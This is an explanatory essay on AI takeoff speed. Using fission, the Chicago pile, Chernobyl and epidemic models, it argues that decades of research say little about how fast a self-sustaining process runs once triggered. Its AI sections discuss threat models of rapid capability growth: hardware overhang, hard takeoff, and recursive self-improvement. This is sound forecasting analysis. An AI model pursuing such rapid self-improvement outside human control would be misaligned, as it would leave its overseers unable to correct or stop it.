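# Slow discovery and fast dynamics: what fission, epidemics, computer worms, crashes and bank runs show about AI takeoff speed

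## What does it mean for discovery to be slow and dynamics to be fast?

An AI takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it, and takeoff speed is how long that transition takes. Guesses range from hours to decades. One argument for a slow takeoff is that AI has taken a long time to get this far. Researchers have been working on it for some seventy years, since a workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field in 1956, so on this argument AI will not get far past the human level in a few weeks.

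For a number of phenomena, the pace of research is a very poor guide to the speed of the thing under study, though the argument treats it as a guide. Physicists spent decades working out how nuclear fission works, but a fission chain reaction in a bomb is over in about a millionth of a second. Epidemics, computer worms, market crashes and bank runs have also moved faster than the people trying to explain them. Whether any of this applies to AI is harder to answer, and requires distinguishing several quantities that everyday language conflates.

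### Three durations

Scientists took decades to learn why snow avalanches happen, which required understanding how layers of snow bond and why a buried weak layer gives way. Before any particular avalanche, snow piles up on the slope for weeks or months until a skier or another snowfall sets it off. The slide itself takes about a minute. None of these durations can be worked out from another. Avalanches happened long before anyone studied them, and the time scientists took to understand them has no bearing on how long a slide lasts.

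The same separation applies generally. The time it takes to understand a phenomenon depends on research pace, or how quickly a field turns effort into results. The time until the trigger is the wait for the event that starts a self-sustaining process. The fast phase is the period that follows, when that process causes rapid change.

Sometimes a fast process can't start until people understand how to trigger it. Viral epidemics occurred long before virology, but a fission chain reaction in a laboratory required people who knew how to arrange one. Advanced AI is like fission in this respect, so slow research delays the date at which a fast phase could begin. It does not determine how long that phase would last. AI forecasters already have separate terms for the two. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, uses "timelines" for how long advanced AI takes to arrive and "takeoff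 speeds" for what happens once it has. Seventy years of AI research is evidence about timelines. It is evidence about takeoff speed only if we also assume that whatever made the research slow will slow what follows. That could be true, since the fast process in an AI takeoff might itself consist of research, but it needs a separate argument.

### What sets the speed of a fast phase

In a self-sustaining process, events cause more events of the same kind. The multiplication factor, m, is the average number of new events that each event causes. Reactor physicists call it k, which the University of Idaho textbook chapter *Neutron multiplication factor* defines as the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. Epidemiologists call it R, the average number of people each infected person infects.

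The threshold lies at m = 1. Below it, every chain dies out, and one starting event leads on average to 1/(1 − m) events in all, counting itself. That is 10 events at m = 0.9 and 100 at m = 0.99. Above it, some chains still die out by chance, but the average chain grows until something stops it. So m can rise slowly and steadily for years with little visible effect, until the last few hundredths before the threshold change how the whole system behaves.

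The value of m alone doesn't determine how fast the system grows, because m counts events without measuring the time between them. Growth also depends on the generation time, T, which is the average time between an event and the events it causes. Dushoff and Park (2021), in *Speed and strength of an epidemic intervention*, call R the "strength" of an epidemic and its growth rate the "speed", and argue that disease modellers have paid too much attention to strength. For an Ebola-like disease with an R of 1.5 and a mean generation time of 16 days, they calculate that the number of new cases doubles about every 26 days. For HIV in South Africa in the 1990s, they estimate a growth rate of 45% a year, which means doubling roughly every eighteen months, and their assumptions about when people transmit the virus imply an R of about 3.6. HIV had the higher R but took some twenty times as long to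 double, because many transmissions happen years after the carrier caught the virus.

The relation between m, T and growth follows from counting. Start with one event. After one generation there are m events, after two there are m × m, and after n generations there are m multiplied by itself n times. The number has doubled when mⁿ = 2, which happens after n = ln 2 / ln m generations, where ln is the natural logarithm. Each generation lasts T, so for any m above 1:

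doubling time = T × ln 2 / ln m

With m = 2, the number doubles every generation. Twenty doublings multiply the starting number by 1,048,576, so a million-fold increase takes about 20 generations. How long those generations take depends entirely on T. The table shows the time needed for a million-fold increase at three generation times and, for comparison, three other values of m.

| m | Generations for a million-fold increase | If T = 10 nanoseconds | If T = 5 days | If T = 6 months |
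|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 145 | 1.45 microseconds | 2 years | 72 years |
| 1.5 | 34 | 0.34 microseconds | 170 days | 17 years |
| 2 | 20 | 0.2 microseconds | 100 days | 10 years |
| 3 | 13 | 0.13 microseconds | 65 days | 6.5 years |

One step in a fission bomb's chain reaction takes about ten nanoseconds. For Covid-19, five days is a realistic time between a person's infection and the infections they cause. *Inference of the SARS-CoV-2 generation time using UK household data* estimated a mean of 4.2 or 5.9 days, depending on the model, from infections in British homes in 2020. The figure of six months for one cycle of AI systems helping to build better AI systems is invented.

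Moving down a column of the table changes the answer by a factor of eleven, while moving along a row changes it by a factor of more than a quadrillion. Generation time therefore has the largest effect, and it depends on the particular arrangement as much as on the underlying science. A typical power reactor goes through about 40,000 generations of neutrons per second, according to *Neutron generation*, an entry in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's glossary. Each generation lasts about 25 microseconds, some 2,500 times as long as in a bomb, even though the same kind of nuclei split in both.

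The formula has no term for how long it took to discover the process. If physicists had found fission a century earlier or decades later, every entry in the table would be the same.

### Where the simple formula goes wrong

The formula assumes that every generation is equally long, but real generations vary in length. Wallinga and Lipsitch (2006), in *How generation intervals shape the relationship between growth rates and reproductive numbers*, proved that this assumption gives the highest R compatible with an observed growth rate. Equivalently, for a known R and average T, the formula gives the longest possible doubling time. Variation speeds up growth because early transmissions start chains of their own before the late ones occur.

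The error is small for the Ebola-like disease, where the simple formula gives 28 days instead of 26. For HIV, which some people transmit within months and others after a decade, it gives about four years instead of eighteen months. Covid-19 falls in between. The British household study found that its generation times had a standard deviation of almost five days, about as large as their mean. The mathematics magazine Plus gives a formula for generation times that follow a gamma distribution, a standard curve with a long right tail. If the mean and standard deviation are both five days and R is 2, that formula yields a doubling time of three and a half days rather than five, and a million-fold increase in 69 days rather than 100. The simple formula makes growth look slower than it is, which matters to anyone using it to argue that a process must be slow.

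A fast phase uses up an accumulated stock, such as people without immunity or computers without a security patch. Growth slows as the stock runs down or the process meets some other limit, and this slowing is called saturation. *Estimation of reproduction numbers in real time*, a paper on the British response to Covid-19, notes that an epidemic grows exponentially only while the depletion of susceptible people is negligible. In the simplest models, m is proportional to the remaining stock. An epidemic that starts at m = 2 therefore reaches the threshold when half the population has caught the disease, and new infections then decline.

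Before that point, the remaining stock gives little warning that the end is near. While m stays at 2, each generation uses about as much as all the earlier ones combined, so five generations before the end, about 97% of what the process will consume remains.

The stock often builds up during the quiet years before the trigger, as the snow does on the slope. CeSIA describes a possible equivalent in AI, a "hardware overhang", in which enough computers already exist to run many powerful AI systems but the software does not. Once someone writes the software, many copies could run almost at once. If that is right, a long wait for a breakthrough leaves more stock for the fast phase to consume, which is nearly the opposite of the assumption behind the argument from seventy years.

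The formula also assumes that m and T are constant, so every doubling takes equally long. This simplification matters particularly for AI, because CeSIA associates a fast takeoff with a rising growth rate, where capabilities double in a month, then in a week, then in a day.

### Takeoff, emergence and aftermath

Definitions of takeoff differ. *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2017) describes a "hard" takeoff as one that lasts minutes, hours or days, and a "soft" takeoff as one slow enough that people may be able to step in and correct design flaws. It uses takeoff speed to mean only the rate at which the AI systems' intelligence changes, and argues that the explosion metaphor leads readers to think of upheaval in the outside world. CeSIA's definition includes that upheaval. The narrower definition is more useful here, because capability could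 rise suddenly inside a data centre while factories and governments carried on much as before.

"Slow" is relative as well. CeSIA reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped shape this debate, compares a slow takeoff to the Industrial Revolution running ten to a hundred times faster. If the original took eighty years, a slow takeoff would take roughly ten months to eight years.

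A takeoff can be fast without being discontinuous. A discontinuity is a jump in some measure of a technology, with its size given by the number of years of earlier progress it equals. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* finds that jumps worth more than about ten years are rare. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do whatever a person can do.) *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* counts a takeoff as continuous if capability rises without sudden leaps, even when the takeoff is short. A fission chain reaction, for example, is over in a microsecond but still passes through every doubling on its way up.

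Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, drew the most useful distinction for reading the historical cases. His *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* (2020) splits the idea of a sudden arrival of superhuman AI into two hypotheses. Under "sudden emergence", AI systems matter little for years, and then an extremely capable one appears. Under "explosive aftermath", once the first highly capable system exists, its successors reach superintelligence extremely quickly. Issawiki's *Explosive aftermath* notes that people who talk of a "hard takeoff" often leave unclear which of the two they mean.

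In *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Garfinkel doubted that AI would emerge suddenly. He said that the classic accounts of AI risk tend to assume a "brain in a box", a program with roughly human abilities that appears over a day or a month in a world that AI has barely changed. He thought it at least as easy to imagine AI systems becoming more general and taking over more tasks each year. On that path, the first system able to do everything a person can do would already be far better than people at most of it. The start of a takeoff would also be harder to identify, because no single moment would count as reaching human level.

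Later evidence has mostly gone the same way. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) judges large jumps in AI capability unlikely. It takes most seriously the possibility of a threshold effect, such as a level of coherent reasoning that unlocks many abilities at once. (This ability threshold need not coincide with m = 1.) The paper notes that prompting a model to reason step by step beats direct answers only once the model is large enough, but that performance with step-by-step reasoning still improves smoothly with scale, so the apparent jump is the point where two smooth curves cross.

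Seventy years of piecemeal progress is decent evidence against sudden emergence, because that hypothesis concerns the path up to human level and those years cover most of it. They are much weaker evidence about what happens afterwards. Lempel asked Garfinkel whether narrow systems that are good at programming AI might set off the rapid climb anyway. Garfinkel replied that applied science consists of many different tasks, which machines would take over gradually, so no single year would separate automated science from ordinary science. That makes an abrupt start less likely, but it doesn't settle the speed afterwards, since piecemeal automation could also raise m a little at a time until it passed 1. Growth just above that threshold is slow (at m = 1.01 a doubling takes 70 generations), so much would then depend on how far m kept rising and how short T became.

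Survey researchers have also asked the two questions separately. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), respondents assumed that machines could already do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then estimated how likely AI was to be vastly better than humans two years and thirty years later. The median answers were 10% and 60%. These answers predate the last few years of progress, but they show that researchers could hold a view about what would happen after machines reached that level without committing to a date for reaching it.

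The historical cases are mainly evidence about explosive aftermath. Once a virus has begun to spread or a worm is loose on a network, the trigger has passed, and we can measure how quickly it grew from there, which depends on m and T. Fission is also evidence about emergence, because the first atomic bombs were a jump in explosive power, one of the rare large discontinuities in the historical record.

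## Why did nuclear fission take decades to understand and microseconds to act?

Henri Becquerel discovered radioactivity in Paris in 1896, and the first nuclear reactor ran in Chicago on 2 December 1942. In those 46 years, physicists uncovered a chain reaction whose rate can double in a minute or in ten nanoseconds, depending on how the material is arranged. They knew roughly how fast the first chain reaction would go before they started it.

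### Forty-two slow years and four fast ones

Becquerel found that uranium gives off penetrating rays on its own. In 1911 Ernest Rutherford showed that an atom has a tiny, heavy nucleus, and after the First World War he broke up nitrogen nuclei by firing particles at them. But his particles were positively charged, as nuclei are, so heavy nuclei repelled them. In 1932 James Chadwick discovered the neutron, which has no charge and so can enter even the largest nucleus.

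Rutherford still dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist then in London, took this as a personal challenge, according to *The Birth of the Nuclear Age* (Wattenberg, 1993). That September he realised that if a neutron could set off a reaction that released more neutrons, the process might sustain itself. He filed a patent on the idea the next year without knowing which element would work. Herbert Anderson, who helped build the first reactor, later wondered how Szilard had come to invent the chain reaction eight years before anyone made one.

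In 1934 Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons and split its nuclei without noticing. They expected to make elements slightly heavier than uranium and interpreted their results that way. Fermi won the 1938 Nobel Prize partly for these supposed new elements. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, in Berlin, found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. A barium atom has little more than half the mass of a uranium atom. Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the nucleus had split and that some of its mass had turned into energy. Each split released about fifty million times as much energy as burning a carbon atom.

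After that, progress was much faster. Niels Bohr brought the news to the United States in January 1939, and four American laboratories soon confirmed it. By April two teams at Columbia University had published evidence that fission releases extra neutrons, as Szilard's idea required. The first reactor started up just under four years after Hahn and Strassmann's experiment, and the first nuclear explosion followed two and a half years later, in New Mexico on 16 July 1945.

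War and money explain much of this, but they arrived slightly too late to explain the rush of early 1939. By then, physicists knew the mechanism, in which a neutron splits a uranium nucleus. They mainly still had to measure how many neutrons each fission releases and how many of those cause another fission. Fear of a German bomb then led Fermi, Szilard and others to agree to stop publishing, and led the US government to put up $6,000 for supplies. Its bomb programme, the Manhattan Project, eventually cost about $2 billion.

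The money mattered because the next obstacle was materials. In *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, which he wrote during the war and the government released later, Fermi (1952) thought that obtaining large amounts of very pure graphite and uranium was probably the greatest single difficulty of the project. His first large test assembly, at Columbia in September 1941, reached a k of only 0.87. Raising it took purer materials, which industrial firms had to make, rather than better theory.

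Nobody was looking for fission in the 42 years before 1938. In an essay reprinted in the U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982), Fermi recalled that no one at the start had an industrial or military development in mind. Scientists therefore spent most of the "decades to understand" working on other questions, so those decades are a poor measure of how hard fission was to exploit once someone had recognised it.

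### What k counts

A nucleus of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits easily, releases about 2.4 neutrons on average when it splits. The average number of these that go on to split another nucleus is called k, and the reaction holds steady when k is exactly 1. The other neutrons escape through the surface, or nuclei absorb them without splitting. Uranium-238, which makes up more than 99% of natural uranium, absorbs many, and a trace of boron in the graphite can absorb enough to stop the reaction.

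Slowing the neutrons raises k, because slow neutrons are much more likely than fast ones to split uranium-235. Graphite slows neutrons as they bounce around in it, and it absorbs very few of them. Enlarging the assembly also raises k, because volume grows faster than surface area and a smaller share of the neutrons escapes. A mixture whose k would exceed 1 if no neutrons escaped therefore has a critical size at which k reaches 1.

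The Chicago team's tests gave a k of about 1.07 for uranium metal in graphite and 1.03 or 1.04 for uranium oxide, assuming an infinitely large assembly. The small excess over 1 had to make up for all the neutrons that a real assembly would lose through its surface. Replacing one brand of graphite with a purer one raised k by 0.007, more than ten times the amount by which the finished reactor exceeded the threshold.

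### The Chicago pile

Fermi's team built the reactor in a squash court under the stands of a disused football stadium at the University of Chicago. They called it a pile because it was a stack of nearly 400 tons of graphite bricks, many of them holding lumps of uranium or uranium oxide. It had no radiation shield and no cooling system. The team slid strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, into slots in the pile, and any one strip was enough to keep k below 1.

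Crews worked on the pile almost around the clock from mid-November 1942. Neutron counts taken as it grew suggested that it could sustain a chain reaction at about the 56th layer. On the evening of 1 December, the crew laid the 57th layer, stopped, locked the cadmium in place and waited for Fermi.

The next morning he had a young physicist, George Weil, pull out the last control rod a little at a time. After each step the counters clicked faster and then settled at a new steady rate. Uranium nuclei occasionally split on their own, which starts new chains. Below the threshold, the count settles where new chains start as fast as old ones die out. At a k of 0.9994, the average chain runs to nearly 1,700 neutrons. Fermi worked out each level on a slide rule and showed the others where on the graph the pen would stop.

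At 11:35 a safety rod slammed into the pile, startling everyone in the room. Someone had set its trip level too low. Fermi said he was hungry and sent them all to lunch.

In the middle of the afternoon Fermi asked Weil for another foot and told Arthur Compton, who ran the project, that this time the trace would climb and keep climbing, which it did. The pile reached about half a watt, or some 16 billion fissions a second, before the safety rods went back in. Accounts differ on how long this took. The U.S. Department of Energy says the pile ran for 28 minutes, from 3:25 to 3:53, but adds in a footnote that the official starting time is now 3:36. The Nuclear Museum says Fermi shut it down less than five minutes after he announced that it had gone critical. The two accounts may be counting from different moments.

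Norman Hilberry spent the experiment holding an axe, ready to cut a rope and release an emergency rod. Argonne National Laboratory quotes him as saying later, "I felt silly as hell." He had some reason to, because the reaction grew so slowly.

### Why the pile took a minute to double

With all the cadmium out, k was about 1.0006, so doubling took ln 2 / ln 1.0006, or about 1,156 generations. To turn that into seconds, we need the generation time.

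Most fission neutrons, called prompt neutrons, leave the nucleus at the instant it splits. *Prompt and Delayed Neutrons*, part of a US Department of Energy training handbook, divides a prompt generation into the time a neutron takes to slow down, the time it then wanders before fuel absorbs it, and the time the struck nucleus takes to emit new neutrons. In a graphite pile the wandering takes longest, and the whole generation lasts about a millisecond. If all neutrons were prompt, the 1,156 generations needed to double the intensity would take 1.2 seconds. In a minute, if the pile held together, the intensity would double about fifty times, a rise of more than a quadrillionfold.

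A few neutrons come late, however. Some of the fragments of a split nucleus are radioactive and give off a neutron only when they decay. Physicists already had measurements of this during the war: Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official account that the US government released in 1945, reproduces an experiment that found half-lives between 2.5 and 57 seconds. The modern values in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Delayed Neutron Fractions for Various Fuels* put the delayed share for uranium-235 at 0.65%, in six groups with half-lives from about a quarter of a second to 56 seconds. The average delay is about 12.5 seconds, so the average generation time is:

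T = (0.9935 × 0.001 s) + (0.0065 × 12.5 s) ≈ 0.082 s

Only one neutron in about 150 is delayed, but the delayed neutrons account for 99% of the average generation time. *Reactor Theory (Neutron Characteristics)*, another part of the handbook, repeats the calculation with a prompt generation time twenty times shorter and still gets an average of 0.0813 seconds.

Multiplying 1,156 generations by 0.082 seconds gives a doubling time of 95 seconds, but Fermi measured roughly one minute. Most of the gap arises because the simple formula uses the same length for every generation, when real generations last from a millisecond to more than a minute. Treating the six groups of delayed neutrons separately lowers the result to about 76 seconds.

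Many retellings say that the intensity doubled every two minutes, including Yudkowsky's *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), which uses the pile in an argument about self-improving AI. The figure probably comes from Fermi's report, which gives a "relaxation time" of about two minutes. Smyth explained this term as the time the intensity takes to double, but physicists normally use it for the time to grow by a factor of e (about 2.718), which the U.S. Department of Energy's *Reactor Kinetics Summary* calls the reactor period. The six-group calculation gives a period of 110 seconds and a doubling time of 76 seconds. If Fermi used the term in its usual sense, his two figures are consistent, and the doubling time was closer to one minute than two.

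The pile responded even more slowly closer to the threshold. Its relaxation time was about four hours when one of the control strips was a centimetre from its critical position. Fermi found the pile easy to hold steady by hand. Its operators moved a rod a centimetre or two now and then, mostly to make up for changes in atmospheric pressure.

The safety rods took about two seconds to go in, far less than the time the intensity took to double. *Prompt and Delayed Neutrons Summary*, from the same handbook, states that control would be impossible without delayed neutrons. That is a little too strong for the Chicago pile at a k of 1.0006, where the intensity would only have roughly tripled while the rods went in. But at a k of 1.005, it would have risen some 20,000-fold in those two seconds. A reactor with only prompt neutrons would have had to stay extremely close to the threshold for these rods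 to control it.

### The second threshold

Delayed neutrons slow the growth only while the chain reaction needs them to keep going. If k rises above about 1.0065, prompt neutrons alone can sustain the reaction, a state engineers call prompt critical. Delayed neutrons still arrive, but they no longer limit how fast the reaction grows, and the effective generation time drops from about a tenth of a second to a millisecond or less.

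A reactor has two thresholds less than one per cent apart. Its power rises over minutes or hours just past k = 1, but past the second threshold it can rise faster than any operator could react. In a prompt-critical example from a training text by the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, the power would multiply by 2 × 10⁸⁶ in one second. A real reactor would run out of fuel or fly apart long before that. According to the same text, operators of one type of research reactor, the TRIGA, make it go prompt critical on purpose. The TRIGA's fuel multiplies neutrons less well as it heats up, so each burst of power shuts itself off.

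A nuclear explosion also runs on prompt neutrons, but no graphite slows them down, so each generation lasts only about ten nanoseconds. If the number of fissions doubled every generation, one fission would grow to about 10²⁴ in eighty generations, or 0.8 microseconds. Half a kilogram of uranium contains roughly that many atoms. The same eighty doublings would take about a hundred minutes at the Chicago pile's pace.

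### Nine seconds at Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986 the operators of unit 4 at the Chernobyl power station, in Soviet Ukraine, were testing whether a turbine could power the cooling pumps as it coasted to a stop. The reactor was producing 200 megawatts of heat, about 6% of full power, and the operators had pulled out most of the control rods to keep it at that level. In this design graphite slowed the neutrons, while the cooling water mostly absorbed them. When the water boiled into steam, it absorbed fewer neutrons, so k went up.

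The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the IAEA, published a detailed chronology in its second report on the Chernobyl accident, in 1992. The test began at 1:23:04 a.m. At 1:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, and the control rods started to move in, which would take about 18 seconds. Below the absorbing part, the rods had graphite sections that pushed water out of the bottom of the core, so for the first few seconds the shutdown raised k there. At 1:23:43 alarms went off for excessive power and for how fast it was rising. At 1:23:49 a pressure signal indicated that fuel channels had burst. Explosions then destroyed the reactor.

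The rods therefore needed eighteen seconds but had only nine. In Chicago, the safety rods had needed two seconds to stop a reaction that took 76 seconds to double. In most reconstructions of the accident, the core passed the prompt-critical threshold. That threshold was closer than it would have been with fresh fuel, because uranium fuel builds up plutonium as it is used, and plutonium releases a smaller share of its neutrons with a delay. The U.S. Department of Energy puts that share at 0.2%, less than a third of uranium-235's.

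The theory of reactor physics was more than forty years old by then, so ignorance of it was not the main problem. Engineers had even measured the rods' perverse effect at another reactor of the same type in 1983. But people took years to act on what they knew, and the plants were still using the same rods at the time of the accident, when the reaction took only seconds.

### Finding the threshold before crossing it

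Fermi did not have to cross the threshold to find out where it was. Each night during construction, his team left a piece of indium foil near the centre of the pile, where neutrons made it radioactive. In the morning they measured how radioactive it had become. As the pile grew the count rose, slowly at first and then steeply:

| Completed layers | Count per minute | Effective radius squared, divided by count |
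|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 |
| 47 | 1,940 | 52 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |

At the critical size the neutron count would in principle become infinite, but it is hard to tell from a steepening curve where that will happen. Fermi instead plotted the last column, the ratio of the squared radius to the count. In a material just good enough to reach a k of 1 at infinite size, the count at the centre would grow with the square of the radius, so the ratio would stay constant. In a better material the count grows faster, so the ratio falls and reaches zero at the critical size, which is much easier to estimate by extending a falling line.

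The U.S. Department of Energy credits Fermi with predicting the critical point "almost to the exact brick" days in advance, but judging from the readings, that precision seems to have come late. A straight line through the values at layers 36 and 47 reaches zero near layer 53, while one through the values at layers 51 and 54 reaches it at layer 56. At three or four layers a day, the better estimate probably became available only a day or two before the crew stopped. The earlier estimate erred on the safe side, since it would have made them careful too soon.

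The calculations made before construction were less accurate. The team had designed a sphere of about 75 layers, but the pile went critical at three-quarters of that height. Fermi concluded that the earlier tests had underestimated k by 0.003 or 0.004. That error is small for such a calculation, but it is about six times the margin by which the finished pile exceeded the threshold. If the crew had built to the plan without taking readings, they would have crossed the threshold nearly twenty layers before they expected to. Fermi could use theory to choose the right quantity to measure and to extrapolate from the readings, but he had to take those readings from the pile itself.

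The method worked because the pile's behaviour below the threshold was closely related to its behaviour above it. Individual fissions are much alike, and uranium emits a few neutrons on its own, so the experimenters could count neutrons from the first layers onwards. The method would have been useless if the pile had produced no detectable neutrons until the 56th layer.

Even so, nobody had ever run a chain reaction with k above 1. The U.S. Department of Energy's *CP-1 Goes Critical* quotes the official historians of the US Atomic Energy Commission, who called it a "gamble" to try a possibly catastrophic experiment in a crowded city. The people in charge trusted the calculations enough to commit to a plant that depended on such a reaction before anyone had produced one. On 1 December, the day before the pile ran, General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, wrote to the du Pont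 company authorising it to design and build a full-scale plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington State. The plant would cost $350 million.

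## Why do epidemics outrun the study of them?

Unlike the Chicago pile, an epidemic needs no theory to start. Plague spread from Asia across Europe in the fourteenth century and killed up to a third of the population between 1346 and 1350, as Brauer (2017) recounts in *Mathematical epidemiology*. Alexandre Yersin identified the plague bacterium in 1894. A general mathematical explanation of why epidemics grow and then stop came in 1927.

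### From germs to equations

Aristotle wrote about invisible living creatures as a cause of disease, and Antonie van Leeuwenhoek saw microorganisms through early microscopes in the seventeenth century. According to Brauer, Jacob Henle first stated the germ theory of disease in 1840. Louis Pasteur and Robert Koch established it over the following decades, and in 1882 Koch announced that he had found the bacterium that causes tuberculosis.

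Some useful knowledge about epidemics came before anyone knew the mechanism. In the 1850s John Snow worked out from the times and places of cholera cases in London that the infection was coming from a water pump in Broad Street. Almost a century earlier, Daniel Bernoulli had calculated that inoculation with smallpox, which protected most people but killed a few, would raise average life expectancy by more than three years, according to *How mathematical epidemiology became a field of biology*.

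Identifying a germ doesn't explain why an epidemic takes off in one year and not another, or why it ends while many people are still healthy. Public health doctors did most of the early work on those questions. Ronald Ross, a British doctor in India, found malaria parasites in the stomachs of mosquitoes in 1897 and won a Nobel Prize for his malaria work in 1902. He built a simple model of infection passing between mosquitoes and people. It implied that malaria would die out once mosquitoes fell below a critical number, though most people then believed it would persist as long as there were any mosquitoes. Field trials later supported Ross. He published the first version of the model in 1908 and a more general set of equations in 1911, hoping to found a new science, as *Ross, Macdonald, and a Theory for the Dynamics and Control* describes.

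In Edinburgh, William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick took the problem further in *A Contribution to the Mathematical Theory of Epidemics* (1927). They started from the difficulty of finding any cause that seemed big enough to explain the size of the epidemics that regularly struck almost every population. They also doubted the two usual explanations of why epidemics end, which were that everyone susceptible had caught the disease or that the germ had grown weaker.

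### The susceptible-infected-recovered model

Their simplest model sorts a population of N people into three groups. S people are susceptible, I are infected and can infect others, and Z have recovered with immunity or died. (Textbooks call the third group R, but R already stands for the reproduction number here.) Three equations give the daily change in each group:

dS/dt = −β × S × I / N

dI/dt = β × S × I / N − γ × I

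dZ/dt = γ × I

β is the number of people whom each infected person would infect per day if everyone were susceptible. As the susceptible share S/N falls, more of those contacts are with people who can no longer catch the disease. γ is the rate at which infected people recover or die, so an infection lasts 1/γ days on average. The same equations describe a computer worm if vulnerable machines take the place of susceptible people.

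The second equation contains the threshold. The number of infected people grows only while β × S/N is larger than γ, which is the same as:

R = (β / γ) × (S / N) > 1

At the start nearly everyone is susceptible, so R is β/γ, the number of infections one case causes per day multiplied by the number of days it is infectious. Epidemiologists call this value R₀, the basic reproduction number. Kermack and McKendrick had no name for it and expressed the threshold as a population density below which no epidemic could occur.

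Suppose one infected person arrives in a city of a million, with β at 0.5 and γ at 0.2. An infection then lasts five days on average, and R starts at 2.5. Growth is exponential at first, because S has hardly changed. By day 29, 1% of the city has caught the disease. That rises to 10% by day 37 and 60% by day 47. At that point only 400,000 people are still susceptible, R has fallen to 1, and the number of infected people peaks at about 233,000.

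The epidemic doesn't stop there, because those 233,000 people go on infecting others, though each of them infects fewer than one person on average. Kermack and McKendrick derived an equation for the share of the population, p, that catches the disease by the end:

1 − p = e^(−R₀ × p)

For an R₀ of 2.5, 89% of the city eventually catches the disease. The other 107,000 or so people never do, even though they have no immunity and the germ is as infectious as ever. So an epidemic can end without running out of susceptible people and without the germ becoming less infectious, which are the two usual explanations.

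The equation also explains how a large epidemic can start with no obvious cause. Kermack and McKendrick found that when a population slightly exceeds the threshold, an epidemic infects about twice as many people as the excess. With an R₀ of 1 there is no epidemic, but with an R₀ of 1.1 about 18% of the population falls ill. A slightly more infectious germ or a slightly more crowded town can therefore bring on a large epidemic. Kermack and McKendrick also warned about the stock of people that accumulates when a population keeps growing without an epidemic: "The longer the epidemic is withheld the greater will be the catastrophe".

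Kermack and McKendrick compared their model with records of plague deaths in Bombay between December 1905 and July 1906. Their curve doubles every 12 days at first and peaks at 890 deaths a week after about four months. It roughly follows the recorded deaths, but this was a weak test. Plague in Bombay spread among rats and their fleas before it reached people, and Kermack and McKendrick said that none of their assumptions strictly held. They also chose the curve's parameters to fit deaths that had occurred two decades earlier.

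The model leaves out chance, which matters when only a few people are infected. Brauer points out that an outbreak can die out even when R is above 1, because the first few people may infect nobody by chance. With the constant rates used above, the probability that the chain of infections from one case dies out is 1/R, or 40% in the example. If ten infected people arrive separately, the probability that all ten chains die out is about one in ten thousand. A disease may therefore reach a city several times before it takes hold, and the date of the trigger depends partly on chance even when R and the generation time are fixed.

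### Why measles is barely faster than Covid-19

R is a poor guide to the relative speed of Covid-19 and measles, as it is for Ebola and HIV. Plausible values for the first form of Covid-19 are an R of 2.5 and a generation time of 5 days, for which the simple formula gives a doubling time of 5 × ln 2 / ln 2.5, or about 3.8 days. Textbook values for measles are an R of about 15 and a generation time of about 12 days, which give 12 × ln 2 / ln 15, or about 3.1 days.

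Measles has an R six times as large as Covid-19's, but its doubling time is shorter by less than a fifth. Cases double in about three-quarters of a generation for Covid-19 and a quarter of one for measles, but each measles generation is 2.4 times as long. Because growth depends on the logarithm of R, each further increase in R also adds less speed than the one before.

This comparison depends on how much generation times vary, which the simple formula leaves out. The model city had the same R and average generation time as the Covid-19 example, but its early doubling time was 2.3 days rather than 3.8. The model has a constant recovery rate, so some people recover within hours and others after weeks, and generation times vary widely. Wallinga and Lipsitch showed that in this model R equals 1 plus the product of the growth rate and T. Applied to measles, that relation gives a doubling time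 of about 14 hours, which cannot be right because people with measles infect nobody for the first week or so.

Real generation times vary less than that. For measles, *An investigation of a measles outbreak in Japan and Taiwan, China* uses a mean of 11.7 days and a standard deviation of 3 days. For Covid-19, *Quantifying SARS-CoV-2 transmission suggests epidemic control with digital contact tracing* (Ferretti, Wymant and colleagues, 2020) reports a mean of 5.0 days and a standard deviation of 1.9, based on 40 pairs of people in which one had clearly infected the other. With those standard deviations, the gamma formula gives doubling times of about 3.5 days for Covid-19 and 2.8 for measles, so the two remain close.

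The R of 15 for measles is less certain. *Estimating the basic reproduction number of measles in low-and middle-income settings* (Fu, Sbarra and colleagues, 2026) fitted a model to 172 surveys of measles antibodies from 57 countries. The estimated R was within the usual range of 12 to 18 for only 13% of the surveys, and below it for three-quarters. The median for surveys from 2011 to 2019 was 5.2. At that value, measles cases would double about every five days, more slowly than Covid-19 cases.

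R matters much more for stopping an epidemic than for its speed. *The importance of the generation interval in investigating dynamics and control* (Park, Bolker and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two idealised kinds of control. Vaccination and social distancing reduce transmission by a fixed proportion, so they have to cut it by more than a factor of R, which means fully protecting 60% of people when R is 2.5 and 93% when R is 15. Contact tracing isolates infected people at some daily rate, which has to exceed the growth rate of the epidemic. In the two examples, health workers would have to isolate about a sixth of the remaining infected people each day for Covid-19 and a fifth for measles. Two epidemics whose case counts grow equally fast can therefore need very different vaccination campaigns.

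### Measuring Covid-19 as it spread

By 2020 the theory was more than ninety years old, and scientists identified the new coronavirus within about ten days of the first official report of a pneumonia cluster in Wuhan. But the theory gives only the form of the curve. Researchers have to measure R and the generation time for each new disease, using data from the epidemic itself.

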